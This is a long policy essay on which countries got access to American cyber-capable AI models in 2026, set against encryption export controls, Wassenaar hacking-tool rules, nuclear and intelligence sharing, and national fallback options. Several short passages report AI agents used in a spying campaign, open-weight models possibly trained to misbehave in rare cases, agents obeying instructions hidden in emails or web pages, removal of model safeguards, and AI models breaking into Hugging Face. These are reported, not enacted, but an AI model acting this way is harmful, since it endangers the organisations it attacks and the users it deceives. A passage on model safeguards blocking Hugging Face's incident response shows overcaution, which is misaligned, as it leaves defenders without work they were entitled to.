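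A hospital in Nairobi uses many of the same operating systems and browsers as one in Boston, so it can install the same public patches. Software used only in one region is harder to protect. If a few dozen African banks rely on a local supplier's payment system, no member has an obvious reason to examine it, and the supplier is probably too small to become a member.

The International Monetary Fund has warned that attackers may target developing countries because their defences are weaker, and APRA repeated the warning to Australian financiers. Chatham House expects talk of a club of trusted partners to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. RUSI thinks many governments will turn to open-weight models, often Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

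### Alliances, important software or bargaining

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has explained its choices country by country. When the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations in late June, the administration did not say why it had approved them, DW reported. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred by comparing the reported cases.

Twelve of the 14 countries on the list belong to NATO or the Five Eyes or have a defence treaty with the United States. The exceptions are Switzerland, which is neutral, and India. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* notes that India is in neither NATO nor the Five Eyes. Closer allies did not get access sooner. Canada and Australia, which share intelligence with the United States, joined in the same round as India. Alliances also cannot explain why some Japanese banks got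 Mythos when British ones did not, or why Anthropic left UK AISI out of the early testing of Mythos 5.1 in September.

The importance of a country's software and infrastructure is closer to Anthropic's stated reason. It explains Samsung and SK Hynix, whose chips are in computers all over the world, and India, which has huge digital payment systems. But it would also favour China, which makes a large share of the world's phones and network equipment. The reported list includes New Zealand, with about five million people, but not Brazil or Indonesia, which each have more than 200 million. A New Zealand company might still qualify if it sells widely used software. HSBC, which operates in dozens of countries, is harder to reconcile with this explanation.

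Bargaining best explains how Japan got access. Its finance minister asked for it, Bessent promised it, and it came a week late. India negotiated with Anthropic and Washington at the same time. Commercial competition may also have helped, since OpenAI was offering its own model to Japanese and British banks while they waited for Anthropic's.

Bargaining is a weak explanation for who got access. The European Union had far more to bargain with than most countries, including a large market and a law that allows heavy fines, yet access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not confirmed until September. Macron made his case to Trump's officials in person and got no commitment, while Canada and New Zealand got access without any publicly known deal. Almost any result can look like the product of a negotiation afterwards, and only Japan's case has a documented promise with a date.

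The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the decision. Rivalry with the United States was enough to exclude China, a company could get access because its software was widely used, and a well-placed minister could speed up the process. None of them explains who had Mythos 5 on 26 June or Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On both dates, only organisations in the United States had access, regardless of whether a foreign government was a close ally, ran important systems or had negotiated well.

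## What earlier controls and sharing arrangements show

The US government had often decided which friendly countries could have a sensitive technology. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption. In 2013 it joined other countries in controlling trade in hacking tools, and in January 2025 the Biden administration ranked countries for access to AI chips and models. The government had also shared or withheld secrets about nuclear weapons, intercepted communications and software flaws. Countries left out often found or built a substitute, but this could take years.

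### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. US law originally treated almost all encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 could break one of these keys in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own standard, would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years.

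Some foreign customers could buy stronger encryption than others. Financial institutions and subsidiaries of American companies could buy certain 56-bit software early on. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which had taken over export controls on commercial encryption a few months before, agreed to approve keys of any length in software made for financial transactions. Insurers and health organisations gained similar access in 1998. The rules of January 2000 freed most sales to private customers but still restricted many sales to foreign governments, because national communication systems were the main target of American eavesdropping.

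Banks were also among the first foreign organisations to get Mythos, and the NSA could have a similar reason to hesitate about foreign governments getting it. A foreign ministry that uses the model to repair its network may close a flaw the agency was exploiting. But no official has given this as a reason for withholding the model.

From late 1996, a manufacturer could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if it promised to develop key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Officials dropped this condition for exporting stronger encryption in 1998, before the two years were up. It had already done some damage, since European governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government.

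Breaking the rules could bring criminal penalties, but software is hard to stop at a border. Phil Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read, and the government did not challenge the publication.

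Foreign companies responded by making their own encryption products. By 1999 there were 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, about 22% more than 18 months earlier, according to *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The German company Brokat began by selling banks better encryption than American browsers offered, and eventually held half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

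Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, partly funded that survey. But a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which had the opposite interest, also found that the controls could cost American companies sales. It reported that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled.

In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close partners, and the United States did the same a month later. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the American controls failed because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Their judgment is fairer to the policy, since an agency that wants to read other people's messages gains from every year of delay. But this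 history is less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI models, because open-weight models now catch up in months.

Encryption also kept its value. A good 128-bit program from 1999 could protect messages for decades, so an excluded government needed to find only one. By contrast, Mythos Preview had a stronger successor after nine weeks. A government that always wants models close to the most capable needs a steady supply of new ones, which gives the supplier more influence than the encryption companies had.

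### The Wassenaar entry on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which 42 countries, including Russia and most EU members, coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on a list of items to control, and each applies it through its own laws. In 2013 Britain and France got the members to add "intrusion software" to the list, after the Arab Spring had shown that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents, according to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

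By definition, intrusion software had to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal sequence of instructions so that it ran someone else's. The members controlled the products that generate, operate or deliver this software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because defenders need to send each other samples of malicious code.

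That distinction did little to reassure security researchers. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, point out that diverting a program's execution is an ordinary engineering technique. Microsoft's Detours library does it to patch and monitor running software, and an early Windows firewall, BlackICE, installed itself that way. Bratus and colleagues were especially worried about controls on tools that generate exploits automatically, because defenders use these tools to decide which flaws to fix first.

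In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed an even broader version. A researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad, or to show it to a foreign colleague in the US. Researchers also feared that governments would grant licences more readily to people who handed over their exploits first. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year, reportedly after spending more than $1 million studying the rules (SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*). The control was aimed at dictators, but it also discouraged people who help fix software, because such contests lead to patches.

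The department withdrew its proposal after many objections. American negotiators failed to change the Wassenaar text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The members narrowed one part of the entry to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted updates that a system's owner has authorised. They also exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the American response to Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the US delegation and welcomed the changes. Hinck was more cautious, because the basic definition still seemed to cover some legitimate security tools.

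The American rules that followed set licence requirements according to who the recipients are and what they want to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) list banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries as favoured users, who can receive the controlled items without a licence in any country that is not under embargo. Other private users in countries such as China can receive them without a licence only for disclosing flaws or responding to attacks. Government bodies in countries of concern generally need a licence. No recipient is exempt if the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will attack a system without the owner's permission.

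The controls did not reliably keep surveillance tools from the governments they were aimed at. Reports of European companies selling these tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the entry in 2015.

The controls probably don't cover a general-purpose model like Mythos Preview, even though it can write exploits. They apply to products "specially designed or modified" for that purpose, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

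An exemption for defensive work would be easier to enforce with a hosted model than with an exported tool. In 2015 nobody could check what a customer did with a program after it was exported, whereas Anthropic can see what its users ask Mythos to do and cut them off. It still has to tell defenders from attackers by their requests.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced almost no restrictions on advanced chips, countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost none, and all other countries fell in between.

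A company in the middle group could import about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, each year without a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Each country in the group could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud providers that met strict security standards could exceed the cap, but could not put more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

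The rule was also the first to control a model's weights. It covered closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers could send the weights only to organisations headquartered in the favoured countries, and those organisations had to keep the weights secure. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that one provision could apply to such models anywhere in the world.

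Yet the rule probably would not have kept Mythos from a foreign ministry, because a customer who uses a model remotely never receives the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials had concentrated on chips and weights and largely neglected what foreigners can get by asking a model questions. Some answers could already count as controlled technology, but a developer can't classify each one in real time.

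The rule's most obvious weakness was diplomatic. The middle group included India, Israel and Switzerland. It also included Poland and Portugal, so the rule treated European Union members unequally. A government could negotiate for more chips, but the rule set out no way to move up a group. The Carnegie Endowment reported complaints from India and Israel in particular, and recommended adding the whole EU to the top group.

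On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. It objected, among other things, that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, but had not yet issued the formal notice of withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski write that no replacement followed.

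Because the rule was barely applied, it cannot show whether dividing countries into three groups would have worked. It does show how those excluded react to a published ranking. They know where they stand and whom to complain to, and in this case a new administration was willing to listen. Thirteen months later, the June directive put all foreigners in one category, including citizens of the 18 favoured countries, who had no advance notice from a published list.

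The Carnegie Endowment also expected that if Washington replaced the rule with separate bargains, officials would get stuck in dozens of negotiations they lacked the staff to handle and end up with lopsided deals or a backlog. Access to Mythos has partly followed this pattern. Japan's finance minister could get an answer from the US treasury secretary in weeks, while international members of Glasswing waited for talks with no published timetable.

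### Nuclear secrets and the British bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. In 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec that neither country would use the weapon against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. In 1944 they also agreed to continue working together after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them.

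On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It restricted all information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel, unless the government chose to release it. The law made no exception for Britain. Anyone who passed on restricted information intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Diffie and Landau call this kind of control "born classified" because the information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

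Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It had people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and who still knew what they had learned there. In 1948 Britain gave up its say over the use of American bombs and let the United States have more of the uranium ore the two countries controlled. In return it got information on a few subjects, not including weapon design. Britain tested a bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952, a little over six years after the Act.

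The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and passed secrets to the Soviets. His exposure in 1950 made it much harder for Britain to argue for renewed sharing. The case is a precedent for American officials worried about theft from Glasswing's members. But Fuchs had stolen the secrets before the Act, so excluding Britain didn't prevent that leak and delayed an ally.

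Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik that October persuaded the US government that it should pool scientific effort with its allies. Congress amended the law the next summer to let the government share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The agreement limits what each can pass to other countries, and since 2024 it has had no expiry date.

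Britain therefore regained access to American designs once it had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without them. A government that draws the same lesson for AI would build its own model first and negotiate afterwards. That strategy suited nuclear weapons much better, because the bomb Britain tested in 1952 was still useful after six years of development. A national programme that took six years to match Mythos Preview would produce an obsolete model in 2032. Developing specialist skills may be a cheaper way to gain bargaining power. UK AISI has no leading model of its own, but developers have given it early access partly because its staff are good at finding weaknesses.

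The two cases also differ in what a partner keeps after losing access. The British scientists took their knowledge home. A security team that has used Mythos for six months keeps its patches and some experience of working with the model, but neither will help it build a copy of the model.

### Intelligence among the Five Eyes

In March 1946, Britain and the United States signed an agreement to share intercepted communications. This expanded intelligence sharing between them five months before Congress ended nuclear sharing with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act. One likely reason for the difference is that each side still needed intelligence from the other. Britain had skilled codebreakers and listening posts around the world, and new intercepts arrived every day. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the agreement over the following decade, forming the group now called the Five Eyes.

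The agreement, which stayed secret until 2010, made exchange the normal practice. A partner that wanted to withhold a category of material needed the other's consent. Neither could reveal the arrangement to a third country or bring one in without the other's consent. Intelligence services apply a related rule, originator control, to individual reports. If the NSA gives Britain a report, Britain cannot pass it to France or publish it unless the NSA agrees.

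No court enforces these terms between governments, but a government that breaks them may receive less from its partner next time. After New Zealand turned away nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in 1985, the United States cut back the intelligence it supplied, although cooperation within the group continued. In 2010 an English court made the British government publish a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. Ministers had warned that this would endanger future sharing. In 2013 Parliament allowed courts to hear more such evidence in secret.

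Countries outside the group had reason to fear that it was spying on them. Diffie and Landau recount that in 1999 the European Parliament received a report on Echelon, a Five Eyes system for intercepting satellite and other commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that Echelon served American business. The US government said it did not pass secret intelligence to American companies, but a former CIA director acknowledged that commercial espionage was at least part of Echelon's purpose. Governments that had disagreed about encryption then all wanted more of it, which helped end the American export controls.

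An arrangement for AI models could copy the Five Eyes' practice of sharing by default. The supplier would need a reason to withhold a new version, so a partner would not have to negotiate again for each one. Britain had no comparable promise when it lost early access to new models in September 2026.

Originator control would be more troublesome. An intelligence report can be useful even if only ten people read it, but a software flaw remains dangerous until its maintainer hears about it and users install a patch. Suppose ENISA finds a flaw in a hospital system used across Europe. If it had to ask Washington before telling the maintainer, the hospitals would remain exposed while it waited for an answer. Any consent rule would need an exception for reporting flaws, much like the one the Wassenaar countries added in 2017.

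### Flaws that the government keeps

When an American agency finds a software flaw that nobody else seems to know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a board with members from the intelligence services and civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. The NSA runs the secretariat.

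The board weighs how widely people use the affected software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. It is supposed to favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. It can also choose a limited disclosure, such as telling an ally in confidence, and it reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret. The charter exempts some flaws that agencies obtain from companies or foreign partners under secrecy agreements.

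Other governments have no seat on the board, even when their own hospitals run the software. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit. The WannaCry attackers used it in May and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States has no closer intelligence partner than Britain, but the partnership did not protect hospital computers that had not been patched.

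Britain published a similar process in 2018. In 2021 China began requiring technology companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, which could give Chinese intelligence services early knowledge of the flaws.

The process depends on flaws being scarce enough to discuss one at a time. In fiscal year 2023, the US government disclosed 39 flaws through it, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000. The comparison is rough, because most of those came from companies that have no obligation to the board and intend to fix them. But if US agencies use Mythos to find flaws at anything like the same rate, the board will have to rely on general rules, or agencies will in effect decide for themselves which flaws to disclose.

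A government that gets Mythos only through Washington therefore has to worry about both whether it can use the model and whether American agencies will tell it what they have found in the software it runs.

### Mythos beside the six precedents

| Case | Copying | Substitutes | Can the supplier take it back? | Private ownership | Written terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Easy, even from a printed book | 805 foreign products by 1999 | No | Mostly private | Published rules and individual licences |
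| Hacking tools, since 2013 | Easy once sold | Other sellers, some with weaker oversight | No, though it can stop updates | Mostly private | Published list, which each country applies itself |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Weights easy, chips very hard | Open-weight models and Chinese chips | No, but it can stop later shipments | Private | Published, with countries in groups |
| Nuclear information, 1946 to 1958 | Possible for those who had learned it | Britain's own programme, after six years | No | State | Law, then a treaty |
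| Five Eyes intelligence | Easy, but against the rules | Few of similar reach | No, but it can stop new reports | State | Secret until 2010 |
| Undisclosed flaws | Others can find the same flaw | Independent discovery | No, once disclosed | Flaws in mostly private software, known to the state | Public charter, secret decisions |
| Mythos access, 2026 | Model hard, findings easy | Open-weight models, after about seven months | Yes, within hours | Private, with government influence | Company rules published, government framework not |

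In all six cases, the supplier could not take back what the other side already had. Washington could refuse the next licence or withhold the next report, but the British still knew how a bomb worked and the German banks still had their software. Anthropic, by contrast, can cut off everyone's access to a served model in an evening, as it did after the June directive.

Satellite navigation is a closer comparison in this respect. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny others the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They think promises are even less credible for AI, because the companies that own the models also answer to shareholders and creditors. The comparison fits the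 political reaction well, but a satellite system lasts for decades, and Europe had time to build Galileo slowly.

Substitutes matter more for Mythos than for most of the earlier cases because they arrive quickly. American law lets the Commerce Department loosen a control when foreigners can get something comparable elsewhere, but Just Security points out that the department examines one item at a time. In the 1990s the government did not apply this test to encryption at all, even after the Commerce Department had taken over the licences. If officials ignored foreign AI models in the same way, they could deny allies a tool that any criminal could download.

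The short lead also makes ordinary negotiation too slow. The Wassenaar countries needed four years to fix their entry on hacking tools, and Britain waited twelve for a full nuclear agreement. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days to prepare, more than half of a seven-month head start. An agreement about one model would probably be out of date by the time the parties signed it. A useful agreement would have to cover future models, as the Five Eyes agreement covered future messages.

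Private ownership makes that harder to promise. The two governments that signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958 owned the designs they were exchanging, but Washington doesn't own Mythos. It could promise Britain or Japan that it would not block access, but Anthropic would still decide whether to offer the model, at what price and with which safeguards. Anthropic could sign a contract to provide the model, but it cannot promise that the Commerce Department won't interfere. An ally that wanted the security Britain got in 1958 would need commitments from both Washington and Anthropic.

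## What governments without secure access can do

By early December 2026, no foreign government had announced a binding promise of continued access to American cyber-capable models. The June directive led politicians in several countries to call for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data that their own country controls. Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August that almost no dependent state can afford to train models that keep up with the leading ones. They recommended combining cheaper measures, so that a cut-off would weaken a country's defences without disabling them.

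Most of the costs in the table are their estimates, which they offer only as orders of magnitude.

| Option | Cost | What it secures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security work | Varies; no advanced model needed | Protection against the most common intrusions | Unknown flaws in a state's own software |
| Open-weight model on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A model that nobody abroad can switch off | Weaker than the best closed models |
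| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | Languages and tasks that the market neglects | Needs someone else to keep publishing weights |
| Staff to test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Independent judgement of what a model can do | Specialists leave for better-paid jobs |
| Shared regional computers | €200 billion target for the EU's programme | More computing power than one small state can buy | Imported chips and slow joint decisions |
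| National frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the computers | The most independence | The price multiplies every year |
| Negotiated access | Political concessions | Use of the best models | The supplier may break its promise |

### Security work that needs no frontier model

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even AI-run campaigns like this one have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They conclude that a poor country almost certainly gets more protection today from fixing these weaknesses than from training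 a model.

A hospital group that cuts its patching time from a month to two days also benefits more from the public patches that Glasswing produces. But fast patching can't protect software that only one ministry uses. To protect that software, the ministry needs a model or a team of good human testers.

### Keeping a fallback model at home

A government that runs an open-weight model on domestic computers can't be cut off from abroad, but it needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

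Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the model weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can cut off access as easily as Anthropic can. They also want organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to practise switching to the fallback. Choosing different producer states would in practice mean using one American and one Chinese supplier, which many American allies would find hard to accept. President Trump gave American national security agencies similar instructions in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, telling them to use models from several suppliers and keep control of how they operate.

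An older or weaker model can still sort through logs, review code and help decide which patches are most urgent. It may even be more useful than the best closed model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

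Woodward and Rogoyski describe a model that lags behind the leading ones as "a floor, not parity". A state that relies on such a model may face attackers with a better one, including attackers who have stolen a closed model or tricked their way into using it.

### Whether to trust Chinese weights

Governments without secure access will often fall back on Chinese models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

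On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned American companies against becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight AI models. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products. The companies they examined used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

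The comparison with Huawei is only partly right for a government that runs a downloaded model on an isolated computer. The Chinese developer can't see what the government asks or turn the model off. But the developer could have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and the chairs are right that ordinary tests may miss this. For example, a model reviewing a ministry's code might overlook a particular kind of flaw. A government can reduce the risk by checking important results with another model and by blocking the computer's outgoing traffic.

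An outsider can also turn a badly protected model against its user. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The risk is greatest when the agent reads emails or web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions, and lower when it only examines the government's own code and a person approves every change. The figure covers only DeepSeek's models, so it is a poor guide to Kimi or GLM.

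The chairs also cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Both points are good reasons to worry about publishing such weights, but they give a defender little reason to avoid the model, since attackers will have it either way.

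The supply of new Chinese models is uncertain too. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some recent Chinese models have licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A government that has saved the weights could keep running its copy but might not get later versions.

Washington could also interfere, and in July it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish between a service that a foreign company operates and public weights that an American company runs itself. That distinction is sensible for allied governments too. Two days later, technology companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as good as those attackers use. Microsoft (2026) lists Cisco and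 CrowdStrike among the signatories, so even some of Glasswing's launch partners did not want to depend entirely on closed models.

The House chairs acknowledge that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones on price and performance. Until it does, a dependent state that rejects all Chinese models will usually have to accept a weaker or more expensive fallback.

### Mistral's European model

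The French company Mistral offers one such alternative. It previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and planned to test it for about three weeks with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights came out on 29 October.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in regulated industries ask for "business continuity" more than anything else, because they fear losing access to closed models. Mistral's published results don't quite support his claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. In those results, Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, well above GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but below two other Chinese models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash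 (57%).

Large 4 is further behind the best closed models. On a test of coding agents it scored 41%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. But it may suit a European ministry that distrusts both Washington and Beijing and can accept a model slightly weaker than the best Chinese ones. The ministry would still depend on American chips, because Mistral trained the model on Nvidia hardware and the ministry would probably run it on the same.

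Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 of these chips. Woodward and Rogoyski treat 100,000 chips as the standard number for training a frontier model in 2026. A wealthy country or a group of smaller ones could therefore afford to train a model near the open-weight frontier, even if that model could never match the best closed ones.

### National programmes and shared computers

The June cut-off alarmed European politicians. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called it "another wake-up call", according to Kerry. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

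The European Commission had published its main plan, the Technological Sovereignty Package, nine days before the directive. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but in June the Commission still had not said exactly where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

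Governments elsewhere were already spending on sovereign AI too. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects. The table lists four of the larger programmes, using figures from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Budget | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested since early 2024, at home and abroad | American chips and export conditions |
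| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned | American technology and rules |
| EU (InvestAI) | €200 billion target, including four or five large computing centres | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million for domestic companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan | American frontier models |

These sums pay for much smaller computers than those used to train frontier models. The EU's centres would have about 100,000 chips each, so five of them together would have fewer than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American site. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

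The cost of keeping up also rises quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. A country that spent $1 billion on a run in 2027 would need to spend about $5.8 billion in 2029 to keep up at the slower rate, or $12 billion at the faster one. Matching an existing model gets cheaper, because better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months, leaving an eighth after two years. A determined state can therefore build the equivalent of an old model at a reasonable price, though it can often download one for free.

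Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries. Wachter doubts that an all-out race is worthwhile if the gap is only a few percentage points. The gap for writing exploits was much larger in July, so Wachter's argument is stronger for defenders than for spies, who rely on exploits.

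Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the cost of training and running models. The partners would need to agree in advance who gets priority, because a cut-off would probably leave them all needing the shared computers at the same time.

### When a fallback pays for itself

A government has to decide whether to buy a fallback it may never need. This section uses invented figures to illustrate the choice.

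Suppose a state can build a fallback computing centre for $100 million, use it for five years, and spend another $20 million a year on staff and electricity. The total cost averages $40 million a year. Without the centre, losing access to an American model would cost the state $500 million in stalled work and successful attacks. For simplicity, assume the centre would prevent all of that loss.

The expected yearly loss is the chance of a cut-off in a given year multiplied by $500 million. The fallback is worth buying if this loss exceeds $40 million, which happens when the chance is above 8%.

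Before June, the state puts the yearly chance of a cut-off at 5%, as if it had seen one in 20 years. After a cut-off happens, it is as if the state had seen two in 21 years, so its estimate rises to 9.5%.

| Situation (illustration) | Chance per year | Expected yearly loss | Buy the fallback for $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any real cut-off | 5% | $25 million | No |
| Just after one | 9.5% | $47.6 million | Yes |
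| Four quiet years later | 8% | $40 million | No difference |

Whether the cut-off lasted 18 days or six months makes no difference, because the state counts only how often access ends. Even a short and fairly harmless order can therefore make spending $40 million a year worthwhile, and the effect takes four years without a cut-off to undo.

A state that was surer of its original estimate would react less. If it had based its 5% on two cut-offs in 40 years, one more would raise the estimate only to 7.3%, and it still wouldn't buy the fallback. The result also depends on how much of the loss the fallback prevents. At 60%, it would save about $29 million a year after the cut-off, which is less than its price. A state that stood to lose $1 billion should have bought a fully effective fallback even before June.

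Few foreign governments lost close to $500 million in June, because most had no access to Mythos 5 and the order didn't cover Mythos Preview. A loss that large is more plausible for a government that has built a model into its daily work.

The main objections to Woodward and Rogoyski are about the size of these numbers. Some people expect June to remain an exception, which would make another cut-off unlikely. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. In September, a month after they wrote, the White House asked for models to be kept from British testers. That partly supports their view, although this time officials made the request privately.

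Others say controls on models are futile because open-weight models spread anyway. If so, a cut-off would do little damage. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a control which eventually fails can still harm a country for "months or years". Recent evidence suggests the harm would last months. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier. A third objection is that AI hacking ability may level off, so an old model would be good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unwise to plan on this, because recent forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly come too early.

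They admit they are generalising from a single cut-off. Their case for a fallback is still fairly strong, because the same computers are useful in ordinary years for sensitive work that a ministry doesn't want to send abroad.

### Bargaining for a guarantee

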